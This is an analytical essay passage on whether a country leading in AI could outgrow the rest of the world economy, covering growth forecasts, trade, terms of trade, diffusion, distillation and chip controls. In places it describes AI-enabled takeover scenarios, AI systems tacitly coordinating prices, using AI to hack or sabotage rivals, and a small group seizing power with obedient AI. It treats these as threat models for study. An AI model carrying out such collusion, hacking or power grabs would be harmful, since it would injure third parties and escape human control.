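The American economy is growing quickly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimates that GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter. That is within Moll and Imas's 4–5% range, but one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). In late November, Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) reported a running estimate of 2.9% for the current quarter.

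AI explains part of the recent growth, mostly through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the accompanying stock market boom is included. The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment, so much of the production happens abroad. An American AI boom can therefore raise the output of America's trading partners well before it widens the gap between American growth and theirs.

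A lasting rise in growth would have to show up in productivity, or output per hour worked. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports official figures showing that productivity rose by 2.1% in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the average for the current business cycle at 2.2% a year, about the same as the American average since the Second World War. Furman sees signs of a small boost from AI but calls them debatable.

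### What the forecasts imply for the growth gap

None of these forecasts includes a growth rate for the rest of the world. The table assumes that without AI the United States would grow by 2% a year and everyone else by 3%, close to recent rates. It shows how long the United States would take to grow from a quarter to half of world output if each growth rate lasted. In the last column, AI adds half as many percentage points to growth elsewhere as it does in the United States.

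| Forecast | American growth | Years to half if only the US speeds up | Years to half if others get half the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% | never | never |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 55–110 | at least 220 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.4% | 46 | 157 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 9–16 | 20–37 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15.4% | 9 | 19 |

If Moll and Imas are right, outgrowing the world would take at least half a century, even if AI didn't speed up growth in any other economy. Double-digit growth would make it possible within a decade or two, but only if the boom lasted that long. Two years of the extreme scenario would raise the American share of world output only from 25% to 30%.

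Faster growth everywhere would not help the leading country outgrow the others. If AI added 13 percentage points to every country's annual growth, Americans would be about four times as rich after ten years, but the US share of the world economy would be slightly smaller than it is now.

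## Would trade hold the leader back?

Trade would probably stop a country with a quarter of world output from outgrowing the rest of the world, unless it automated well before the others. If the other countries traded freely with each other, they could grow like a single economy three times its size. A country or bloc that already produced more than half of world output could in principle stop trading and still pull ahead, though it might lose a lot by doing so.

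### The 50% threshold

In Davidson's equation for accelerating growth, larger economies grow faster, and the Forethought essay treats countries that trade with each other as a single economy. Suppose the United States has 25% of world output, the other countries form a bloc with 75%, and everyone gets the new AI at the same time. If the bloc starts out growing at 3% a year, the United States starts at only 1%. After 30 years the bloc's output has risen tenfold and American output by 43%, which leaves the United States with less than 5% of the total.

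The United States could try to reach a majority by making favourable deals with individual members of the bloc, but Davidson doubts this would work. A country whose share would shrink towards zero without a deal has little to bargain with, and the obvious fair deal leaves everyone's share unchanged. A century of trade also hasn't given the United States a majority of world output.

The other countries would have to stay together, though. Their bloc would include China, India, Japan and the European Union, which don't trade freely with each other today. If it split into parts smaller than the American economy, the equation would favour the United States again. A leader could also pass half of world output by automating first. A two-year head start would be enough, for instance, if its output doubled every year.

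If one bloc has 51% of world output and the other has 49%, the larger one is only about 16 months ahead at 3% growth. For that lead to give it 99% of world output, growth would have to speed up until output doubled about every ten weeks. Passing half of world output also matters only if larger economies grow faster, which they don't in Binder's model, where technology stays fixed.

Allies offer a quicker way to a majority of world output, since a US-led bloc already has one at market exchange rates. But the United States would produce about half of the bloc's output, so its allies might worry about what it would do next.

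Davidson illustrates this worry with 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who see this coming might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson's two favourite answers are that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government that can stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second answer wouldn't reassure America's allies, because no government would have authority over the whole bloc.

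### Could a majority economy cut off trade?

No country can currently make everything it needs to keep growing. Davidson accepts this, but imagines that the United States produces more than half of world output and stops trading anyway. He supposes that everyone's output might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level. If the United States started with 60 units and everyone else had 40, they would drop to 20 and about 13. The United States would still have 60% of world output and would still be on course to outgrow the others.

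This works only if both sides lose about the same share of their output. If American output fell to a third and everyone else's only to a half, each side would have 20 units and America would no longer have a majority. A large economy usually depends less on trade than its partners do, because the same volume of trade is a smaller share of its output. But losing one essential input can reduce output by more than the value of the trade lost.

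The harm from cutting off trade also depends on how fast economies grow. Recovering from a threefold fall in output takes about six weeks if output doubles every four weeks, 19 months if it doubles every year, and about 25 years at the 4–5% growth that Moll and Imas expect. Davidson's argument that a few weeks of slower growth might seem worth it for dominance therefore applies only to the fastest case. Early in the boom, recovery would take years. In *The AI industrial explosion*, even the first doubling of energy production takes years, and that calculation assumes existing trade continues.

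*The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) uses changes in tariffs to measure how quickly trade adjusts. When a tariff makes a country's goods 1% more expensive, sales of those goods fall by 0.76% in the short run and about 2% in the long run, with the full adjustment taking seven to ten years. This suggests that buyers can't easily switch suppliers quickly, so a sudden break in trade would be much more costly than a slow one. AI might speed up the switch, but seven years is far longer than any country's likely lead in AI.

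Davidson thinks gradual decoupling is especially plausible. The United States would replace its foreign suppliers step by step, and its output would grow more slowly for a time but never fall. Moderate barriers might benefit the leader slightly. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) models two economies, one with more AI capital and easier access to credit. When barriers between them rise moderately, that economy's welfare increases by 0.08%, mostly because its exports become more valuable relative to its imports. When the two economies are identical, its welfare falls by 0.42% instead. The result doesn't apply to a complete break between the economies.

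The leader might not have to stop trading. Davidson suggests that it could threaten to stop and negotiate a deal that avoids the fall in output but still lets it outgrow the others. In the 60–40 example, however, a breakdown in trade would reduce the United States' output by 40 units and everyone else's by 27. If the two sides split the output saved by a deal equally, the United States would end up with 53% of world output, less than the 60% it started with.

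The leader's bargaining position is stronger in the long run, because without a deal other countries would still fall behind and would also be poorer. They might accept an arrangement that made them rich but economically irrelevant. The leader's government would have to negotiate for all its companies and hold them to the deal, because each company could earn more by selling freely, and its sales would help foreign competitors learn to copy its technology.

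### Falling export prices

A country that makes far more of its own goods usually has to cut their price to sell them. This worsens its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) builds a growth model around this effect. In the model, each country makes its own set of products. If one invests faster than the others, its export prices fall, which makes further investment at home less profitable, while its demand for foreign products makes investment abroad more profitable. In the long run, countries that save more are richer than the rest, but all countries grow at the same rate, even if none copies another's technology.

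The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch to a country's goods when they get cheaper. If a country's output rises n-fold relative to everyone else's, its relative income rises by a factor of only:

n^(1 − 1/ε)

For example, if ε is 3 and relative output rises 100-fold, relative income rises about 22-fold. The table shows the share of world income a country would have if it started with 25%.

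| Rise in relative output | No price effect | ε = 3 | ε = 2.6 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 50% | 41% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 10-fold | 77% | 61% | 58% | 51% | 25% |
| 100-fold | 97% | 88% | 85% | 77% | 25% |
| 1,000-fold | 99.7% | 97% | 96% | 91% | 25% |

When ε is 1, falling prices cancel the whole gain. When it is below 1, producing more would make the country poorer, a case that Acemoglu and Ventura exclude by assumption.

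They estimated ε at about 2.6, using data from 79 countries between 1965 and 1985. When a country grew one percentage point a year faster because it accumulated more capital, its terms of trade worsened by about 0.6 points a year. The estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 1.9 to 13, and they described the evidence as preliminary. Boehm and colleagues' long-run figure of about 2 would imply a stronger price effect.

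When ε is 2, the leader's advantage in income growth is half its advantage in output growth. If its output grew 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, its share of world income would rise from a quarter to half in 22 years, rather than the 11 it would take if its prices didn't fall. Falling prices would slow the leader down, but they wouldn't stop it as long as its output kept growing faster.

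Acemoglu and Ventura argue that the leader wouldn't keep growing faster than other countries, because investment there would become less profitable. This is less convincing for an automated economy. By their formulas, with ε (the price elasticity of foreign demand for a country's products) at 2.6, a hundredfold rise in relative output reduces the return on investment by about 40% if the country exports 30% of its income, and by 16% if it exports 10%. Investors who had been earning 50% a year would still earn 30% after the larger reduction, and would probably keep investing. The model also assumes that every country is small relative to the world, whereas a country with most of the world's output would be its own main customer.

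The leader could also avoid much of the price effect by inventing new products. If its range of products grows in proportion to its income, it never has to sell more of any one product, and prices needn't fall. In Acemoglu and Ventura's extended model, richer countries can't afford a wider range, because each new product requires a fixed amount of labour and wages rise in step with income. AI could change this by making the labour cheap. Acemoglu and Ventura note that if the cost of new products rises more slowly than wages, the range keeps growing and world growth accelerates without limit. That would be superexponential growth, which Davidson expects.

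Trade data suggest that larger economies sell a wider range of goods. *The Variety and Quality of a Nation's Trade* (Hummels and Klenow, 2001) found that models in which each country has a fixed set of products wrongly predict worse terms of trade for countries with more output. *The Variety and Quality of a Nation's Exports* (Hummels and Klenow, 2005) studied 126 exporting countries and found that a wider range of goods accounts for about 60% of the greater exports of larger economies. If the leader's range of products grew in line with that figure, a hundredfold rise in relative output at ε = 3 would give it 94% of world income instead of 88%.

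The leader could also avoid the price effect by making the goods that its partners now sell, since the effect depends on countries making different things. This would take many new industries. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (2026) lists 103 categories of goods that help to build or run AI, though many also have other uses. They made up 12.4% of world exports in 2023, and the five largest exporters sold 55% of them. Japan specialised in 64 of the 103 categories. The goods made up a smaller share of US exports than of world exports.

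A country that sold only AI services would be in a much weaker position. Korinek and Jones use growth models in which the elasticity of substitution between different kinds of work is 0.5 or lower. If the same figure applied to AI and everything else, the world would spend less on AI as it became more abundant. A single seller could limit supply to keep the price up, but competing sellers would drive it down. The leader therefore has a strong reason to build factories as well as data centres.

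### Who captures the gains?

Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most valuable when combined with foreign factories. The Forethought essay gives the example of superintelligent American systems directing German workers to build robots with existing German machines. If one company sold the AI, it could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains. If several companies competed, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains. But competition among a few AI companies could be weak, especially if their systems were good at coordinating prices.

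Bargaining power also depends on how easily each side can find another partner. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated the suppliers are at each stage of AI production. The index in the table is the sum of the squares of every supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

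| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19%, one company | 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three companies | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57%, one company | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93%, China | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100%, ASML | 10,000 |

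AI models are the least concentrated stage in the table, although that figure comes from a single platform that routes requests to different models. So a supplier such as ASML currently has more market power than any AI company. That would change if one company's AI became far better than everyone else's, which is the situation Davidson considers.

ASML is a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. Davidson has debated its importance with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and thinks even a small country could outgrow the world with a long enough lead in AI. Davidson imagines a company that develops AGI first and wants to combine its AI with ASML's knowledge to build better machines. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and work with the second-placed AI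 company instead. If the leader tried to replace ASML, its rival could work with ASML and partly catch up.

Kokotajlo thinks the leader would find a way around this. It could buy ASML, hire away its staff, pay its suppliers enough to switch sides, or use AI to hack the company for its data. He expects the leader could then build its own machines in less than six months. He adds that ASML is probably one of the best examples of a supplier with leverage over the leader, since companies making robots, raw materials and most manufactured goods face more competition and would struggle to hold out together.

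Davidson replies that ASML already guards against hackers, and that much of its knowledge is on offline computers or in people's heads. ASML's factories also contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output, so replacing them would take many months even with much better AI. But he concedes that ASML would lose its bargaining power if the leader could stop everyone else from developing comparable AI for years, for example by sabotage.

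The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether ASML would have anyone else to work with. Some of Kokotajlo's methods, such as hacking and bribery, also go beyond economic growth. A takeover of ASML would be legal, but the Dutch government could block it.

Akimitsu points out that the price of a minor mineral input hardly affects the cost of the final product. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip only 0.9% more expensive. The danger is losing the supply altogether. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

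A determined leader could eventually replace most of these supplies, because their concentration mainly reflects where companies built refineries. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but has about 1% of the reserves. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, the raw material for aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as the world now produces. Mines take longer. Building one at a known deposit takes four to five years, and going from discovery to production takes a decade or more.

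Allies would solve some of these problems for the United States. A bloc that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have the leading suppliers of lithography, packaging and memory, but would still need Chinese minerals. A China-led bloc would lack the lithography machines. Either bloc could badly disrupt the other while the other was still building replacements, so both have a reason to start building them early.

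### Where output is and who owns it

Even if American companies captured most of the gains, much of the output could count toward other countries' GDP. Gross national income would measure those gains better, since it counts what a country's residents earn, including profits from abroad.

Suppose a factory in Germany uses American AI and $30 of German labour and materials to make $100 of robots. The table shows how the output and income could divide between the two countries, ignoring the cost of running the AI.

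| Arrangement | German GDP | American GDP | German income | American income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German owner pays $10 for AI from competing sellers | $90 | $10 | $90 | $10 |
| German owner pays $70 for AI from a single seller | $30 | $70 | $30 | $70 |
| American owner supplies the AI free, and Germany taxes the profit at 30% | $100 | $0 | $51 | $49 |

The factory makes the same robots in every case, but its contribution to American GDP ranges from nothing to $70. A company that owns both the AI and the factory can partly choose where to report its profits, which can distort the figures. In *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder calculated how fast different economies could grow and got a rate of 1.14 a year for Ireland, about twice the average, because multinationals report so much of their profit there.

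Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the country has a big lead in AI. The first robots would come from existing factories, which are mostly abroad, and would then build more robots nearby. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could eventually buy up most of the world's physical capital.

A country has less control over factories it owns abroad than over factories at home. Foreign governments can raise taxes on the plants, regulate them or seize them. If Germany raised its tax on profits from 30% to 60%, American income in the last row of the table would fall from $49 to $28. Kokotajlo compares American-owned robot plants to the factories, mines and railways that European colonisers built in Africa, America and India. Those investments didn't give local people control of their economies, but the colonisers often used force to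 protect what they had built. Without force, an American owner would depend on the host country's consent or on its need for American AI.

Investment also flows the other way. If the leading economy offered much higher returns than any other, foreigners would want to buy shares in its companies. Suppose the leader produced 90% of world output, foreigners owned a fifth of its machines, and all income went to the machines' owners. Foreigners would then receive 18% of world income from the leader and another 10% from their own economies, or 28% in total before tax. The leader could ban foreign investors, but it would have to fund its whole expansion from its own savings.

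## Could the rest of the world keep up by copying?

Other countries could probably copy a leading country's technology fast enough to stop it from outgrowing them, unless the leader made a large, deliberate effort to prevent copying or was so far ahead in AI that nobody else could work out its inventions in time. Davidson finds this the most convincing objection to his argument. A leader has to discover new technology by trying many ideas that fail, while its followers only have to find out what worked. Copying is partly how Japan and China outgrew the United States for decades.

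### How technology spreads

Economists use the term "technological diffusion" for the spread of technology from its developers to everyone else. In the simplest case, someone buys a product and takes it apart. Davidson writes in the Forethought essay that it seems unrealistic to stop a rival country from getting even one copy of a new chip, phone or robot. By dismantling a chip, an engineer can learn how the circuits fit together, but much less about how to print them.

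Published results help too, even when they leave out the details, because companies are more willing to put people on a problem once they know it can be solved. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it included a graph showing that the model did better the longer it worked on a problem. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. Several competitors released reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

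Researchers also spread ideas when they talk to each other and change jobs. This helps followers, but leading companies can also hire their rivals' best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Unlike nineteenth-century manufacturers, an AI company can copy a rival by putting millions of questions to the rival's model and training its own model on the answers, a method usually called distillation. Spies and hackers can steal what companies won't sell or publish, but Davidson suspects that theft accounts for a small part of the spread of technology.

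The last channel is foreign factories that run on the leader's AI, like the German plants that Davidson imagines building robots with American AI. The factories would remain even if the American government later cut off the AI. Davidson suggests that American companies might instruct their AI not to help foreign firms copy American products, but that would only work if those firms couldn't use someone else's AI.

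### Why competing companies spread technology

A country can lose its lead even if every company in it acts in its own financial interest. Suppose five American companies make advanced robots. Each can earn $10 billion by selling them in Europe, but each company's sales also help European manufacturers copy the robots, which eventually costs the five companies a combined $30 billion. The company that sells bears only a fifth of that loss, or $6 billion, so it is $4 billion better off than if it didn't sell. All five therefore sell, and together they gain $50 billion and lose $150 billion. A single company with no domestic competitors would bear the whole loss, so it would not sell its robots there.

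The conflict can be even sharper when one company makes the AI and others use it. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, Davidson imagines an American AI company that sells access to American manufacturers, which use it to invent new products, and could also sell access to German manufacturers, which use it to copy them. The AI company gets paid by both and loses nothing from the copying, because it doesn't own the designs.

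Only a government could stop this, and it would have to give up some growth to do so. Banning foreign sales of AI would greatly reduce the revenue of American AI companies and could send their customers to Chinese ones. It would also reverse current policy. The Council of Economic Advisers describes the Trump administration as seeking global dominance through technology exports, which help win customers but make the technology harder to keep secret. Britain's bans on exporting machinery didn't last, partly because its machine makers also wanted foreign customers.

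### The catch-up model

How much copying narrows the gap depends on its speed compared with the speed of invention. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, proposed a simple way to think about this. Let T be the leader's level of technology, which grows at rate g, and let A be the follower's. Each year the follower closes a fraction φ of the gap between them:

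dA/dt = φ(T − A)

When the gap is small, there is little to copy and the follower grows slowly. As the gap widens, there is more to copy, until the follower is growing as fast as the leader. From then on the ratio between them stays constant:

T / A = 1 + g/φ

The table shows the result for two copying speeds. The lead in time is how many years earlier the leader reached the follower's current level.

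| Leader's growth in technology | Ratio if φ is 5% | Lead in time if φ is 5% | Ratio if φ is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 17 years | 1.04 |
| 10% | 3 | 11 years | 1.2 |
| 30% | 7 | 6.5 years | 1.6 |
| 70% | 15 | 3.9 years | 2.4 |

If AI raised the leader's growth from 2% to 70% and copying stayed at 5%, the leader's advantage would rise from 1.4 to 15. It would take a while to get there, passing 7 after about three years. But if copying sped up 35-fold as well, φ would be 175% and the ratio would go back to 1.4. (A φ above 100% just means that the follower closes most of any gap within a year.)

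Suppose output rises in proportion to technology, and a country starts with a quarter of world output and a 1.4-fold technological advantage. If its advantage grows to 15-fold, its share of world output rises to 78%. That is enough to outgrow the world, but its share then stops rising because the other countries are growing just as fast. To reach 99%, it would need an advantage of about 416-fold, and with φ at 5% its technology would have to double every 12 days.

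So even slow copying caps the leader's share unless growth keeps accelerating. In one respect, though, the model makes it too easy for followers to keep up, because it assumes they can always use what they copy. In Nelson and Phelps's original version, φ depends on how well educated the follower's workers are. After AGI, it might depend more on how good the follower's AI is.

### Would copying speed up too?

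Daniel Kokotajlo has argued for years that the rest of the world wouldn't keep up by copying. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he considered a future in which AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would then be able to take over the world.

Kokotajlo argued that at several points in the last 300 years, a great power with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered everyone else. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would give the same advantage. He thought an AI project could keep a lead that long, since people would still leak and spy at roughly their usual speed, and investors would fund the project for years without needing it to sell anything. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project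 and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because it rested on confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Public ideas, which everybody can use, are like a strong wind that pushes both cars. If the wind provides 90% of the leader's acceleration, the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

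For outgrowing the world, how many times better the leader's technology is matters more than how many years ahead it is. In the table above, as growth speeds up, the lead shrinks from 17 years to under four, but the leader's advantage in technology increases tenfold. Public ideas are a bigger problem for the leader. If 90% of its ideas are public, a follower with no secret ideas of its own still has 90% as many ideas as the leader. A leader can therefore get far ahead only if it makes most of its discoveries itself and doesn't share them.

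In a 2025 debate with Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that once AI does the research, no human would know the important secrets, and no human spy could join a company of AI systems in a data centre. If the leading economy moved at 100 times normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take a product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Some products might work on principles that people can't understand.

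Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention. A copier starts with more clues than an inventor, and would get those clues sooner if trade were faster.

Kokotajlo and Davidson had different situations in mind. Kokotajlo imagined superhuman AI in one country and unaided people everywhere else, while Davidson assumed Europe would also have strong AI, whether its own, China's or America's. Kokotajlo agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil all had similar AI, copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

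The disagreement is then about how good the followers' AI would be. Kokotajlo roughly estimated, based on the *AI 2027* scenario, that AI six months behind the leader's would speed up research only about a hundredth as much. Davidson estimated that in a scenario that fast, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast. He conceded that Germany might not be able to catch up using Chinese AI in that case.

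But software can't keep improving at that speed forever. Once it slows down, followers reach roughly the leader's level within a few months. Both men accept that if building up factories and robots still has years to go, the followers then have time to copy the leader's machines and catch up, or nearly. They also accept that the leader can outgrow the followers if it already has more than half of the world's useful machinery by then.

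A country that starts with a quarter of the world's machinery would need to double its own stock every 3.8 months to pass half within six months, even if no other country built anything. A country that starts with 1% would need to double its stock about every four weeks. Binder estimates much slower growth, with each doubling taking around a year even after retooling. If those estimates are roughly right, Davidson's argument holds for any lead of a few months.

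Kokotajlo thinks it could go much faster. He sees a more than 5% but less than 50% chance that superintelligent AI could develop something like self-copying nanotechnology in under three months. He also doubts that a leader would wait for its rivals to catch up when it could sabotage them, which might turn a lead of months into one of years.

### How far behind are today's followers?

AI models provide the best evidence so far of how quickly rivals catch up, because testers can run the same tasks on all of them. Most measurements compare the leading closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

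Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long open-weight models take to match earlier closed ones. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute compared models on cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

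| Models and tests | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| Open-weight models on cyber tasks, most of 2025 | 6–10 | Clark |
| Open-weight models on cyber tasks, 2026 | 4–7 | Clark |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
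| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and followers seem to do this more. The true gap is likely larger still, because the leading companies don't release all of their best models. The gap also seems larger for long tasks, at least in cybersecurity.

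Estimates of how far China lagged behind the US in AI changed a lot in the second half of 2026. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on front-end coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, although China Daily is a state newspaper and a small difference in scores can still represent months of progress. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could grow to nine months.

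These lags are far shorter than the decades it used to take to copy industrial technology, but they offer only limited support for Davidson's view that copying will keep pace. If copying had sped up as much as AI progress has, the lag in months should have shrunk. It did shrink on cyber tasks, but on Epoch AI's broader index it grew from three months to four. This increase is closer to what Kokotajlo would expect, though a one-month change could easily have other causes.

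The followers also do their own research. The August 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It* cites an estimate that 37% of the world's top AI researchers work in Chinese organisations and 32% in American ones. A country with that many good researchers might stay close to the frontier even if the leader kept all its advances secret.

### Copying through a model's answers

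Many in Washington blame distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, for much of the progress Chinese models have made in catching up with American ones. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) from Claude. In a separate case, about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller models.

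Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for broad capabilities several-fold, and by much more for a narrow skill such as school mathematics. Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with nearly as many active parameters scored 62.1%, and a very small copy scored 33.8%. Copies also tend to have less factual knowledge, and a model still needs a lot of training of its own to get good at long tasks.

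A leader can close this channel more easily than most others by not selling access to its best model. It would give up revenue, and followers could still see from its products what was possible. Even a follower that learned a new method on the day of its release might need another three months to train a model with it.

### Chip controls

Withholding chips is a different strategy from withholding ideas. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Chinese companies responded by releasing open-weight models, and DW reports that they built many of these on technology that was merely good enough.

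China still produces models a few months behind the best, but the controls seem to have kept its companies short of computing power. Epoch AI found that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It doubts that copying and clever engineering can fully make up for a tenfold difference, and thinks the gap in capabilities is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. In the longer run China could make more of its own chips, and its companies can already smuggle some in or rent them abroad.

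Chips could matter more in an automated economy than they do in today's race to build models, because they would determine how many AI workers a country could run. A country that copied the leader's best AI but had a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of it. Similarly, a country that stole a robot design would still need a factory to build the robots. Controls on chips could therefore slow a rival's growth even if they did nothing to protect the leader's secrets.

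China is now considering controls of its own. In October 2026 it published a draft covering 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict deploying some models overseas, but it exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. It would therefore not restrict most of the current diffusion.

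### Who uses whose AI?

Davidson's side of the debate with Kokotajlo depends on other countries having access to good AI, which they currently have. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter isn't representative, since most Claude users, for example, don't go through it. But The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* also describes fast-growing demand for Chinese models, and attributes part of it to the American government's unpredictable decisions about who can use the best American models.

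A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. So every country with enough chips has at least open-weight models to help it copy other technology. These models would be less useful the faster the frontier is moving. An eight-month-old model might be nearly as good as the leader's today, but during an intelligence explosion it could be far behind.

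Coefficient Giving's 2026 analysis of catch-up growth after AI argues that poor countries will adopt AI in production much later than rich ones, even if their citizens can use the latest chatbots. Machines are expensive, and poor countries pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity. Low wages also give them less reason to automate. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Malawi who costs $2,000.

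In the analysis, if machines are ten times more expensive relative to wages in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country automates about ten years later. That lag is a little longer than the six to eight years it took poor countries to get their first computers and mobile phones after rich ones did, but shorter than the 15 years smartphones took to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

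In the main scenario, rich economies take 15 years to automate fully and eventually grow by about 18% a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. One critic thought even this was too optimistic, since many poor countries never finished adopting the technologies of earlier industrial revolutions.

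Such a delay would do enormous harm to people, but it would do little to help one country outgrow the world. The 5.4 billion people in the analysis live outside China, have an average income of $4,200, and produce only about a fifth of world output at market exchange rates. If their output fell to a fifth of what it would otherwise have been and every other country kept pace with the leader, an American share of 25% would rise to about 30%. To outgrow the world, a country would also have to pull ahead of China, Europe and Japan, which have the money, factories and engineers to copy quickly.

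### What would it take to stop copying?

A leader that wanted to prevent diffusion would have to keep its best AI and its new machines at home, or let foreigners use them only under close supervision. It would need to stop its companies from publishing, guard against hackers and spies, and keep its researchers from leaving with what they know. It would have to keep doing all this while thousands of companies had a financial reason to find exceptions.

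The catch-up model gives a rough estimate of how much the leader would have to slow copying. With technology growing by 70% a year, a country with a quarter of world output and an initial advantage of 1.4 could raise its share to half only if φ stayed below about 22%, meaning its followers closed less than a quarter of the gap each year. A follower that stays six months behind has a φ of about 200%. If other technology spread as fast as AI models do now, the leader would have to cut the speed of copying by about 90%. Factories and machines probably spread more slowly than software, so the task might be easier.

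Davidson doubts that the United States as it is today would make this effort. Shutting out other democracies would make everyone poorer, Americans included, and would offend many people who value freedom and prosperity more than dominance. He sees two ways it might happen anyway. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, which would let it block whatever trades it liked. Or the United States and its allies could extend today's chip controls to AGI to outgrow authoritarian countries. Davidson thinks a coalition like this is more likely, and that China could lead one too if it got ahead in AI.

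A coalition would find it easier to justify the policy to voters, and its members could keep trading with each other. But it would have more companies to police and more borders to watch, and any member could profit by selling to the other side. It would also have to act early, because controls can't bring back machines already abroad. By the time AI has visibly transformed the leader's economy, many of the factories using it may be in other countries.

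## Could one company hold most research capacity, and then most output?

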